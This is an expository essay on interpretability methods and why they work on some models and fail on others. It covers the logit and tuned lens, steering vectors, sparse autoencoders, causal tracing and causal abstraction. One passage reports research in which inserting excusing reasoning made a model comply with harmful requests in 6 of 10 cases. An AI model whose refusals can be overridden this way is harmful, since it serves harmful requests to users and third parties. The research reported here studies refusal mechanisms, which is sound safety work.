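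The context view is stronger once the method matches the question. The gradient suits questions about small changes, but in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues it did no better than chance on images, apparently because a 10% change was too large for it. According to the theory, this kind of failure happens when the slope changes too quickly, but how quickly it changes near a given image depends on the particular network and image. To measure this, a user has to query the network around that image, and a user who can do that can often answer the original question directly, without an attribution method.

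## Why a method works on one model or layer and fails on another

Methods that read or alter activations depend on the particular network, as gradients do. The logit lens is one of the simplest of these methods, and researchers understand why it fails better than they do for most others.

### The logit lens

In its last step, a language model normalises the final activation and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, applied the same step to the middle layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ, the formula is

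LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

where LayerNorm is the model's own normalisation. On GPT-2, the readings moved fairly steadily from layer to layer towards the final answer, so researchers could apparently watch a prediction take shape.

The model's real output is

LayerNorm[h_ℓ + everything the later layers add] W_U

so the logit lens treats the later additions as zero. This does little harm if a middle layer already encodes its prediction in the form the last layer uses. Suppose instead that activations have two dimensions and the model has to choose between "Paris" and "Rome". The column of W_U for Paris is (1, 0) and the column for Rome is (−1, 0). A middle layer stores the answer in the other dimension, as (0, 1) for Paris and (0, −1) for Rome. When the answer is Paris, later layers add (1, −1), which gives (1, 0), and the model answers correctly. But the logit lens reads the middle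 layer, without normalisation, as

(0, 1)·(1, 0) = 0 for Paris
(0, 1)·(−1, 0) = 0 for Rome

The lens therefore shows no preference, although a linear probe on the second coordinate would be right every time.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documents failures of the logit lens on several models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for a sample text before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, in more than half the layers, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

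The lens also favoured some tokens more than the model's output did. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text and compared the averages from the lens with those from the model's output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

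### A translation for each layer

Belrose and colleagues traced the trouble to two causes. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, which the logit lens leaves out. The form of the activations also drifts, so that layers further apart have less similar patterns of variation. The tuned lens has a correction for each cause:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ makes up for the average addition, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the form used at layer ℓ to the one used at the end. In the Paris and Rome example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates is enough. It turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the lens then gives Paris a score of 1 and Rome a score of −1.

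The tuned lens uses a separate A_ℓ and b_ℓ for each layer, trained to match the model's own final probabilities rather than the next token in the text. This training did not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model had not learned. The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens on every model family tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters, and its bias was much lower.

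A lens's fitted translation could produce good predictions from information the model ignores. To check this, "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" identified the directions that most affected the lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and removed each from the model's activations. Directions with larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

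A translation fitted to one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. Translations fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. These tests do not show whether a translation would work on a separately trained model, whose activation dimensions may have quite different uses.

Because the logit lens works better on some models than on others, so do methods built on it. DoLa (Chuang et al., 2024) is meant to make answers more factual. It uses the logit lens to read an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rises between that layer and the last one. Chuang and colleagues reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 1 7B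 from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. It made no difference to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute DoLa's failure to its assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. In their plots, the probabilities of true and false answers stay low and then rise sharply at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an early one does little to separate them. But the plots project activations through the output matrix, as the logit lens does, so they would look the same if a model had computed the true answer much earlier and stored it in another form. DoLa would fail in either case. Only a method that corrects for drift in how layers represent information, such as the tuned lens, could help show whether these models compute their answers late.

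### Steering across concepts, inputs and models

Early reports on steering usually gave its average effect on a few models. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at single inputs instead. They used 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a trait such as sycophancy. For each question, they added the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded

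m = logit of the wanted answer − logit of the unwanted answer

A question's steerability is the slope of m against the strength. If m rises by 2 for each unit of strength on half the questions and falls by 1 on the other half, the average slope is 0.5. Judged by that average, the vector would look successful, although it pushes half the answers the wrong way.

Several real datasets came close to this. Nearly half of their inputs had a negative slope, and some traits hardly responded to steering. Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The wanted answer was option A as often as option B, but the model was easier to steer towards A on some datasets and towards B on others. A vector meant to capture a trait may therefore partly capture a preference for a letter.

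Tan and colleagues compared two quite different models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both. The rank correlation between the models was 0.77, or 0.59 when the prompts were changed after the vectors had been computed. They concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. If so, the concept and the way the questions present it matter more than the model, and steering results from one model are useful when working on another.

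Da Silva and colleagues found much larger differences between models, but they studied other kinds of vector. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs over prompts that each contain ten worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. (Attention heads are units within a layer's attention part.) Adding the vector to the activations on a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer on a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation on a prompt without them. The researchers tested function vectors on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, and task vectors on most of the same models.

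The table shows the share of model–task pairs in which accuracy with steering exceeded a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

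Better settings fixed many of the failures. The search covered every layer, eight strengths and eight choices for the number of attention heads. The second row reports the best result for each pair, so its figure is optimistic. Even so, nearly half the pairs reached less than 90% of the five-example accuracy.

The settings that worked also varied. Tan and colleagues could use one layer per model for all their datasets, but the best layer for function and task vectors differed widely between models and tasks. Researchers first developed function vectors on the assumption that a handful of heads carries the information about a task. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512 heads.

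These results do not contradict the correlation between Llama and Qwen, because 40 concepts can rank in much the same order in two models even if steering is far weaker in one. Two models are also too few to show how much families differ. The tasks differed too, and choosing between two printed answers is easier than producing the right word.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat to look for signs that predict which concepts will respond to steering. A steering vector is the average of many differences between pairs of activations, and steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in a similar direction to the average. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) both point in almost the same direction as their average, (1, 0). The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have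 the same average, but both point in very different directions from it. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for wanted and unwanted answers were well separated along the steering vector's direction.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This supports the theory view because it ties failure to a specific error in the linear assumption that a researcher can measure before steering. Changing the wording of the training prompts altered the vectors' directions but not their overall performance, which suggests the wording was not the main cause of the failures.

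Tan and colleagues point out that successful steering on familiar prompts is evidence only of local linearity, since a smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The linear representation hypothesis claims that one direction works throughout activation space, so testing it requires other prompts. In their experiments, steering vectors often carried over to new prompts, but they tended to do so less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed between the original and new prompts, although this relationship was weak. Steering may therefore be less reliable for producing behaviour a model does not normally show.

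Steering with sparse autoencoders has similar problems. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they could change the output of Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing one of the autoencoder's learned features at a high value. When they set a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum, the model's advice for getting to a nearby shop changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried the same kind of steering on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available autoencoders. They reproduced the basic effect but found it sensitive to the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes.

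Ronge and colleagues point out that researchers label such features based on the texts that activate them, without considering the features' effect on the output. Researchers therefore use steering to check the labels, but the results depend on the layer and steering strength, so a good label can look wrong.

### Six plausible numbers

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six errors that were harder to notice than a steering vector that has no effect, because each produced a believable number. The errors occurred in a research programme on how models decide to refuse requests and whether those decisions draw on moral concepts. The programme studied OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

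The simplest example is an attribution method applied to OLMo-3. The method adds up what each component writes along the refusal direction. The ratio of this total to what the model actually wrote should be 1, but it was 3.05. Llama and Qwen normalise the input to each block (an attention part or an MLP) and add its raw output to the residual stream. OLMo-3 normalises the output before adding it, a step the method had left out.

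A small example shows how the error arises. Suppose two attention heads output (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that their sum is (3, 3). The normalisation divides by the root mean square, which is

√((3² + 3²)/2) = 3

so the model adds only (1, 1). Along the first dimension, the uncorrected method credits the heads with 2 and 1, for a total of 3. Dividing each by 3 gives the correct scores of ⅔ and ⅓. Each block has its own divisor, so the error also distorts comparisons between blocks. In OLMo-3, the share credited to the MLPs was 0.23 before the correction and 0.384 after it. The corrected total was 0.9999 of the true one. The original check had required only that the ratio be at least 0.90, so it let 3.05 through.

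Another error concerned a measure of how much of a direction's length lies within a three-dimensional "moral subspace". At the last token before OLMo-3's answer, directions known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, but 5% of random directions, drawn to match the variation in the activations, scored above 0.557. A low score for the refusal direction would have been uninformative there, because known moral directions also scored low.

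The cause was that activations at this token vary along few dimensions. A standard estimate of their effective number is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. Ten equal variances give 10, and one dominant variance gives a value near 1. Here PR was 14.7, so even a random direction should have about √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 of its length in a three-dimensional subspace.

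On Qwen and Llama, the comparison with random directions failed for a different reason. In Qwen, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions lined up with it. This raised the threshold for a notable score to 0.92 out of 1, which almost no score could exceed. Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every dimension to the same spread, which made the comparison usable in most cases.

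Llama has a similar dominant dimension, but it had little effect on the measurements at the token where the model decides whether to refuse. Rescaling moved the threshold there only from 0.148 to 0.114. The dimension had seemed likely to distort those measurements because it accounts for 32% of the variance, but that figure came from tokens in the body of the request.

The remaining two errors made it look as if reasoning could only push GPT-OSS towards refusal. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that either condemned or excused a request. Condemning reasoning made the model refuse harmless requests, but excusing reasoning failed in all seven attempts to make it comply with harmful ones. With stronger excuses, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases. The first test could not detect a small effect because the model was already refusing the harmful requests firmly. Seven attempts were also too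 few to rule out an effect, since seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 43%.

Llama's refusals seemed much harder to reverse than OLMo's at layer 16, but most of the difference disappeared when the models were compared at layer 12. The comparison used a score that is positive when adding harmful content has more effect than removing it. Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo −0.20 at layer 16, compared with −0.28 and −0.54 at layer 12. Removing harmful content had a clear effect on Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14, which suggests that whether it would refuse was already determined by layer 16.

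All six cases come from one research programme, and each rests on one or two of the four models. Nobody outside the programme has replicated them yet. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the list contains only errors that someone caught, so it gives no estimate of how many were missed. He found one error after publication, when he reread an earlier paper of his own. The paper had reported that a model's late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as its early ones, but correcting for the scale of the activations reduced the ratio to about 2.

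### Which assumption to blame

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the whole set is false. For an interpretability method, let T be its general theory, A its assumptions about this model's architecture and training, and S the assumption that the settings are suitable. If

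T and A and S together imply that the method works

and it does not work, then at least one of the three is false, but the failure does not show which.

Astronomers faced this choice in the nineteenth century, when Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Some kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were no more planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the theory's predictions, some proposed another unseen planet, but nobody found it, and the theory turned out to be at fault. Blaming an auxiliary assumption is reasonable, but the assumption that replaces it needs support beyond the failure it explains.

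The correction for OLMo-3 meets this standard. The architecture's order of normalisation is documented, and the corrected arithmetic brings the total almost exactly to 1. We can attribute the original failure to A and keep the idea that contributions to the residual stream add up. For Llama at layer 16, we can attribute the failure to S, because the same intervention worked at earlier layers.

Failures in steering are harder to attribute to a cause. Da Silva and colleagues say that the assumptions behind the methods are flawed, but they also list other explanations that they could not settle, including differences in training data. They suspected that a second stage of training on better data causes answers to appear only in late layers, but in OLMo, whose developers had released intermediate versions, this was already happening early in the first stage. They also compared features such as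 the number of layers and vocabulary size and found no pattern that explained the failures.

A thorough search of settings helps to assign blame, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the three assumptions are independent, with probabilities of 0.9 for T, 0.7 for A and 0.5 for S, and that the method works only if all three are true. The probability that they all are is 0.315. After a failure, the probability of T is

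(0.9 − 0.315) / (1 − 0.315) ≈ 0.85

and by the same calculation A falls to 0.56 and S to 0.27, so the settings are the main suspect. If the researcher has instead tried so many settings that S has a probability of 0.95, the same failure leaves T at 0.75 and A at 0.25. The theory then loses more credibility than before, but the assumptions about the model lose most.

Sometimes the method works and the mistake is in the conclusion drawn from it. Joshi and colleagues mention the common case of an accurate probe whose direction fails to steer the model. The probe's accuracy is evidence that the model's activations contain the information, but not that intervening along that direction will change the model's behavior.

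A method can also fail on a second model because the two models are less similar than researchers assumed. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude's activations, so they assumed that different models develop similar features under similar conditions. Anthropic could accept every result on Llama and deny that it applies to Claude. But someone who denies this similarity whenever a replication fails cannot rely on it to apply a successful result to other models.

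### Two readings of the tuned lens

A defender of the theory view can describe the tuned lens as correcting a false theory. The logit lens depends on every layer representing its predictions in the same form as the last layer. The tuned lens requires only that each layer hold a provisional prediction that a linear map and an added constant can convert to that form. The new theory explains both of the logit lens's faults, and the map and the constant each correct one.

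The idea that layers improve a provisional prediction step by step also has some support that does not come from the lens. If it is right, each layer should usually move the activation in a direction that reduces the model's error. Belrose and colleagues found that every layer in Pythia 6.9B did so at least 95% of the time, although the alignment was slight. Removing any single layer except the first barely affected the model's predictions, as one would expect if each layer makes only a small improvement.

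On the context view, the repair worked because researchers stopped relying on a general assumption about form and measured it separately at each layer of each model. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, each translation A_ℓ contains about 16.8 million fitted numbers. The theory implies that a suitable translation exists but doesn't specify it, and a translation that works at layer 10 may fail at layer 30. Because the repair depends mostly on the fitted numbers, a defender of the context view can attribute its success to local facts about each layer.

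Both readings fit most of the published results, and calling each translation a small theory of its layer does not settle which is right. One result favours the theory view. In the largest Pythia model, using one layer's translation at another caused more loss when the two layers' activations had less similar patterns of variation (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). This similarity is a general quantity that can be measured without fitting any lens, and it predicted fairly well where a translation would carry over, but only within one model.

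A stronger test would use models from families not used to develop either lens. Before trying the logit lens on them, one group would use the drift between layers to predict where it will fail. Another group would predict the failures from past results alone, for example by assuming that a new model will behave like the most similar model already tested. If drift predicted the failures clearly better, and the tuned lens then corrected them, the theory view would be the better explanation. The context view would gain support if past results predicted the failures just as well, or if the tuned lens also failed on some of the models and drift did not predict which.

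Models with a different order of normalisation would be an especially informative test of whether the tuned lens works because transformers steadily improve their predictions from layer to layer. The logit lens and the tuned lens are both meant mainly for transformers that normalise the input to each block, where this idea fits best, and Belrose and colleagues left out OPT-350M because it normalises later. If the idea explains why the tuned lens works, the lens should do worse on models like OPT-350M, especially at layers whose additions do less to reduce the error. If the lens did equally well on models that do not refine their predictions step by step, its success would need another explanation.

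## Can a method be useful when its theory is false or incomplete?

A method can keep producing useful results even when there is evidence against the theory behind it. Laudan thought this had happened often in the history of science. In interpretability, the best-studied candidates are sparse autoencoders and methods that intervene on a network's activations.

### Superposition and the training objective

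The background theory of sparse autoencoders is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and counting negative results as zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and their readings are both 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

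Researchers call this disturbance interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure it for two features with directions dᵢ and dⱼ and strengths zᵢ and zⱼ as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × the average of zᵢzⱼ

Two features that are never active together do not interfere, however much their directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder estimates the directions by minimising its reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength. Anyone who reads the result as the network's own features assumes both that superposition is true and that the directions that do best on this objective are the true ones. The second assumption can fail even if the first holds. Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are almost always active together, each with strength 1, so that the activation is (1, 1). The true description has a total strength of 2, but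 a single direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), reproduces the activation with a strength of only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours merging the two features into one.

### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the second assumption on artificial data for which the first is true. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each one the total number of features and the average number active.

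When every feature was equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of activations instead of in each one, had a direction close to only 3 of the 3,200 features (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle). In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features, while the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

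A sparse autoencoder can therefore be unreliable even if the superposition hypothesis is true, and a good reconstruction is not evidence that it has found the right features. TopK succeeded in the simpler version, which shows that the task was possible there and that the result depended on the choice of design. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of one another, but Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be even harder.

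### Different features from different runs

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, but researchers can check whether two autoencoders agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting numbers. Each feature has an encoder vector, used to calculate how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which holds its direction. They paired the two autoencoders' features separately by each type of vector, maximizing the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

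By this standard, two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Some unshared features were still interpretable. For example, one run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could predict quite accurately where the feature was active, but the most similar feature in the other run was unrelated.

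Someone who believes in a single set of true features could say that each run finds a different sample of them. The simplest version of this idea fits badly. If every run on Pythia found each feature with a probability of 42%, a feature from one run would be missing from eight others with a probability of

0.58⁸ ≈ 1.3%

Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a run had no match in any of the other eight. Some features would therefore have to be far harder to find than others. The evidence for this is mixed. The rarest features were the least likely to be shared, but many unshared features were fairly common.

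Agreement also fell with larger autoencoders and rose with longer training. The higher agreement in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which started from a much smaller autoencoder, fits this pattern. TopK autoencoders agreed less than an older design that penalises the total strength of feature activations, although TopK did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of learned features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and should not be read as a complete list of what the model uses.

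### Networks and directions that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues made the kind of comparison the *Dead Salmons* proposal calls for. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. That model then used the description to judge whether words marked in other texts had activated the feature. In the larger models, descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, but in the smallest models they scored better for the trained versions. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

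That last result suggests that much of the structure comes from the text. If the input vectors have the form x = Dz, with only a few entries of z active, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change but the strengths z stay the same, so an autoencoder could recover real features of the text from a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found support for this in the words that activated each feature. In the random copies, most features at every layer responded to only one or a few words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The autoencoders therefore did reflect what training had added, although the usual score did not show this.

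Korznikov and colleagues left the network unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. On Gemma 2 2B, they fixed either the directions or the encoder at random values, or let each direction move only slightly from a random start. They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on reconstruction (0.79 for the baseline against 0.85 for the trained autoencoder), descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), predicting a labelled concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that people there speak French.

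Much of this strong performance came from the baseline whose directions could move. With completely fixed directions, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. "Slightly" also meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which leaves a good deal of freedom. A direction can meet that limit and still have a component of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

along a true feature at right angles to its start. A typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a component of about 0.02. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the usual tests accept roughly correct directions than that training contributes nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and not as a verdict on the autoencoders themselves.

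Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied autoencoders for image models and found that standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with each other or with a score based on descriptions. They point out that an autoencoder can have many sparse, nearly perpendicular directions without any of them matching a human concept. Meeting these structural conditions therefore does not confirm the hypothesis.

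### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have also done badly against simpler methods. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large comparisons. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that logistic regression and asking a language model both detected them better than an autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat autoencoder features at steering. Steering is itself fragile, as the attempts on Llama 3.1 8B showed.

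In all of these tasks, the researcher names the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are much more useful when the researcher is looking for concepts that aren't yet known. For example, Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained one on numerical representations of news headlines and looked for features that predicted reader engagement. Jack Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related method to find which concepts a language model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

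The difference has a plausible explanation. An autoencoder's reconstruction contains no information that the original activation lacks, so a classifier fitted to the activation starts with an advantage. But fitting that classifier requires labelled examples of a known concept, and an autoencoder is one of the few methods that can produce a list of candidate concepts from unlabelled data. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2026 version of the argument by Peng, Movva and colleagues, keeps the distinction but drops from its title the advice against acting on known concepts.

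This supports the context view because the autoencoder and its theory are the same in both kinds of task, so neither can explain why it does well in one and badly in the other. The search for unknown concepts can also succeed where the theory is false. For example, a researcher can test on new headlines whether those that ask a question attract more readers, without knowing whether any network uses the concept. The test is essential because a search through thousands of features will find some matches by chance. Lindsey and colleagues' conclusions depend more on theory because they concern what the model represents.

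A defender of the theory view can reply that "less effective" here means worse than a rival method. A feature might detect basketball players correctly nine times out of ten and still be less effective than a classifier that is right slightly more often. Part of the distinction is therefore about which tool to choose rather than whether the tool's results are true.

### What each design can find

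An autoencoder's design affects which concepts it can find. In the ReLU design, a feature is active when w·h + b is greater than zero, so it is active only on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along a line at positions 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU feature can be active for only the first or only the third, but not for only the second. A feature that responds to the distance from a chosen point could be active for only the second.

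*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) identifies what three popular sparse autoencoder designs assume and introduces a fourth, SpaDE, built on different assumptions.

| Design | What it assumes about concepts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Concepts surrounded by others |
| TopK | Concepts differ in angle and need equally many dimensions | Concepts that need more than k dimensions |
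| SpaDE | Distance separates concepts | Concepts that overlap in distance |

The first test of the designs used artificial clusters of points in a plane. Each feature's score was F1, which is 1 only if the feature is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. The ReLU and JumpReLU designs scored 1 on a concept with a flat boundary but never more than 0.5 on a concept without one. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In a second dataset, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK accounted for 80% of a concept's variation only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the concept occupied. SpaDE also had the most selective features on the activations of DINOv2, an image model, for photographs from ten classes.

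These results favour the theory view. Each design's assumptions implied which concepts it would miss, and a design with different assumptions found them. Hindupur and colleagues think there may be no single best autoencoder for all purposes, which sounds like the context view, but here researchers can use a general theory to work out which design suits which arrangement of concepts, rather than learning it from a record of successes and failures.

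The evidence is strongest for the artificial data, which the researchers made to break particular assumptions. Nobody has a full description of how a large language model arranges its concepts, so a user cannot yet choose the design that fits. For example, some models arrange the weekdays around a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of capturing such a shape. Standard autoencoders use a group of directions whose combinations include the whole shape, while other methods use points spaced along it. With a group of directions, a researcher who inspects one feature at a time may see only fragments of the circle. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different runs may divide such shapes into directions differently, which would be another reason the runs disagree.

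### Tracing a fact and editing it

Interventions on a network need a different theory, which includes the idea that the effect of changing one part reveals what that part does. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a language model stores a fact. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as the name of a building the model had to locate, so that the model no longer answered correctly. They then restored one activation at a time to its value in the undisturbed run and recorded how far the right answer recovered. The effects pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, and they changed facts by editing the parameters of one of these MLPs.

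In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact helps to edit it. Working mainly with GPT-J, they edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer. The tracing effect was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits often worked at layers where tracing had found little, and the layer's position predicted success far better.

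The editing method was therefore useful even though part of the reasoning behind it was wrong. The tracing results were correct, since restoring those activations did bring the answer back. The mistake was to assume that the best place to change a parameter is where restoring an activation has the most effect.

Later work suggests that the location of an edit matters if researchers choose it better. In 2024 Phillip Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which components to change. Some relied on a component's effect on the output, and others on an account of how the model looks up the fact. Edits based on this account held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. So the edits that Hase and colleagues studied did not need a correct theory of where facts are stored, but a better theory of recall seems to help researchers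 make edits that last.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

Deleting a component is a simple way to test whether a network uses it, but the rest of the network may make up for its absence. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues deleted the output of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They found that a later attention layer often compensated for part of the deletion's effect, even though nobody had trained the model to cope with missing parts.

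Suppose that component A adds 2 to the score of the right answer. A later component B normally adds nothing, but adds 1.5 when A's contribution is missing. Deleting A then lowers the score by

2 − 1.5 = 0.5

Deleting A does lower the score by 0.5, but it is wrong to conclude that A normally contributes only 0.5. Only that conclusion depends on the method's assumption that the other components keep working as before. A researcher who suspects that B is compensating for the loss of A can hold B at its normal value while deleting A, and the score then falls by the full 2.

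Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that compensation also occurs in other model families when researchers delete single attention heads. It is usually incomplete, but sometimes exceeds the original loss, and it varies too much between prompts for researchers to multiply their results by a standard correction. Some of it comes from the model's last normalisation. Removing one contribution can make the final activation smaller, and dividing by that smaller size scales up the remaining contributions.

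### When a network implements an algorithm

Deleting or restoring a component can show that it matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard, under which a network implements an algorithm if corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm have corresponding effects.

For example, a network receives four objects and must determine whether the statements "the first two are the same" and "the last two are the same" are both true or both false. One possible algorithm computes whether the left statement, L, and the right statement, R, are true, then compares the results. On one input, L is true and R is false, so the algorithm answers no. If we replace that value of L with the value from another input where L is false, L and R are both false and the algorithm answers yes. A researcher makes the same swap in the part of the network that seems to encode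 L and checks whether the network's answer also changes to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

A network may spread L over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to the activation, swap some of the resulting coordinates and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the coordinates for L taken from the other run)

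The usual method, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns φ from examples but requires it to be a linear map that preserves lengths and angles. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction, which comes from the linear representation hypothesis.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without the restriction, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for the task, under conditions they consider reasonable. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The network also needs enough neurons at successive stages to match the steps of the algorithm.

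These conditions are enough because φ can act as a lookup table. Since each activation belongs to only one input, φ can identify the input and supply the value the algorithm would give L. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can choose an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network then passes every test, although φ performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

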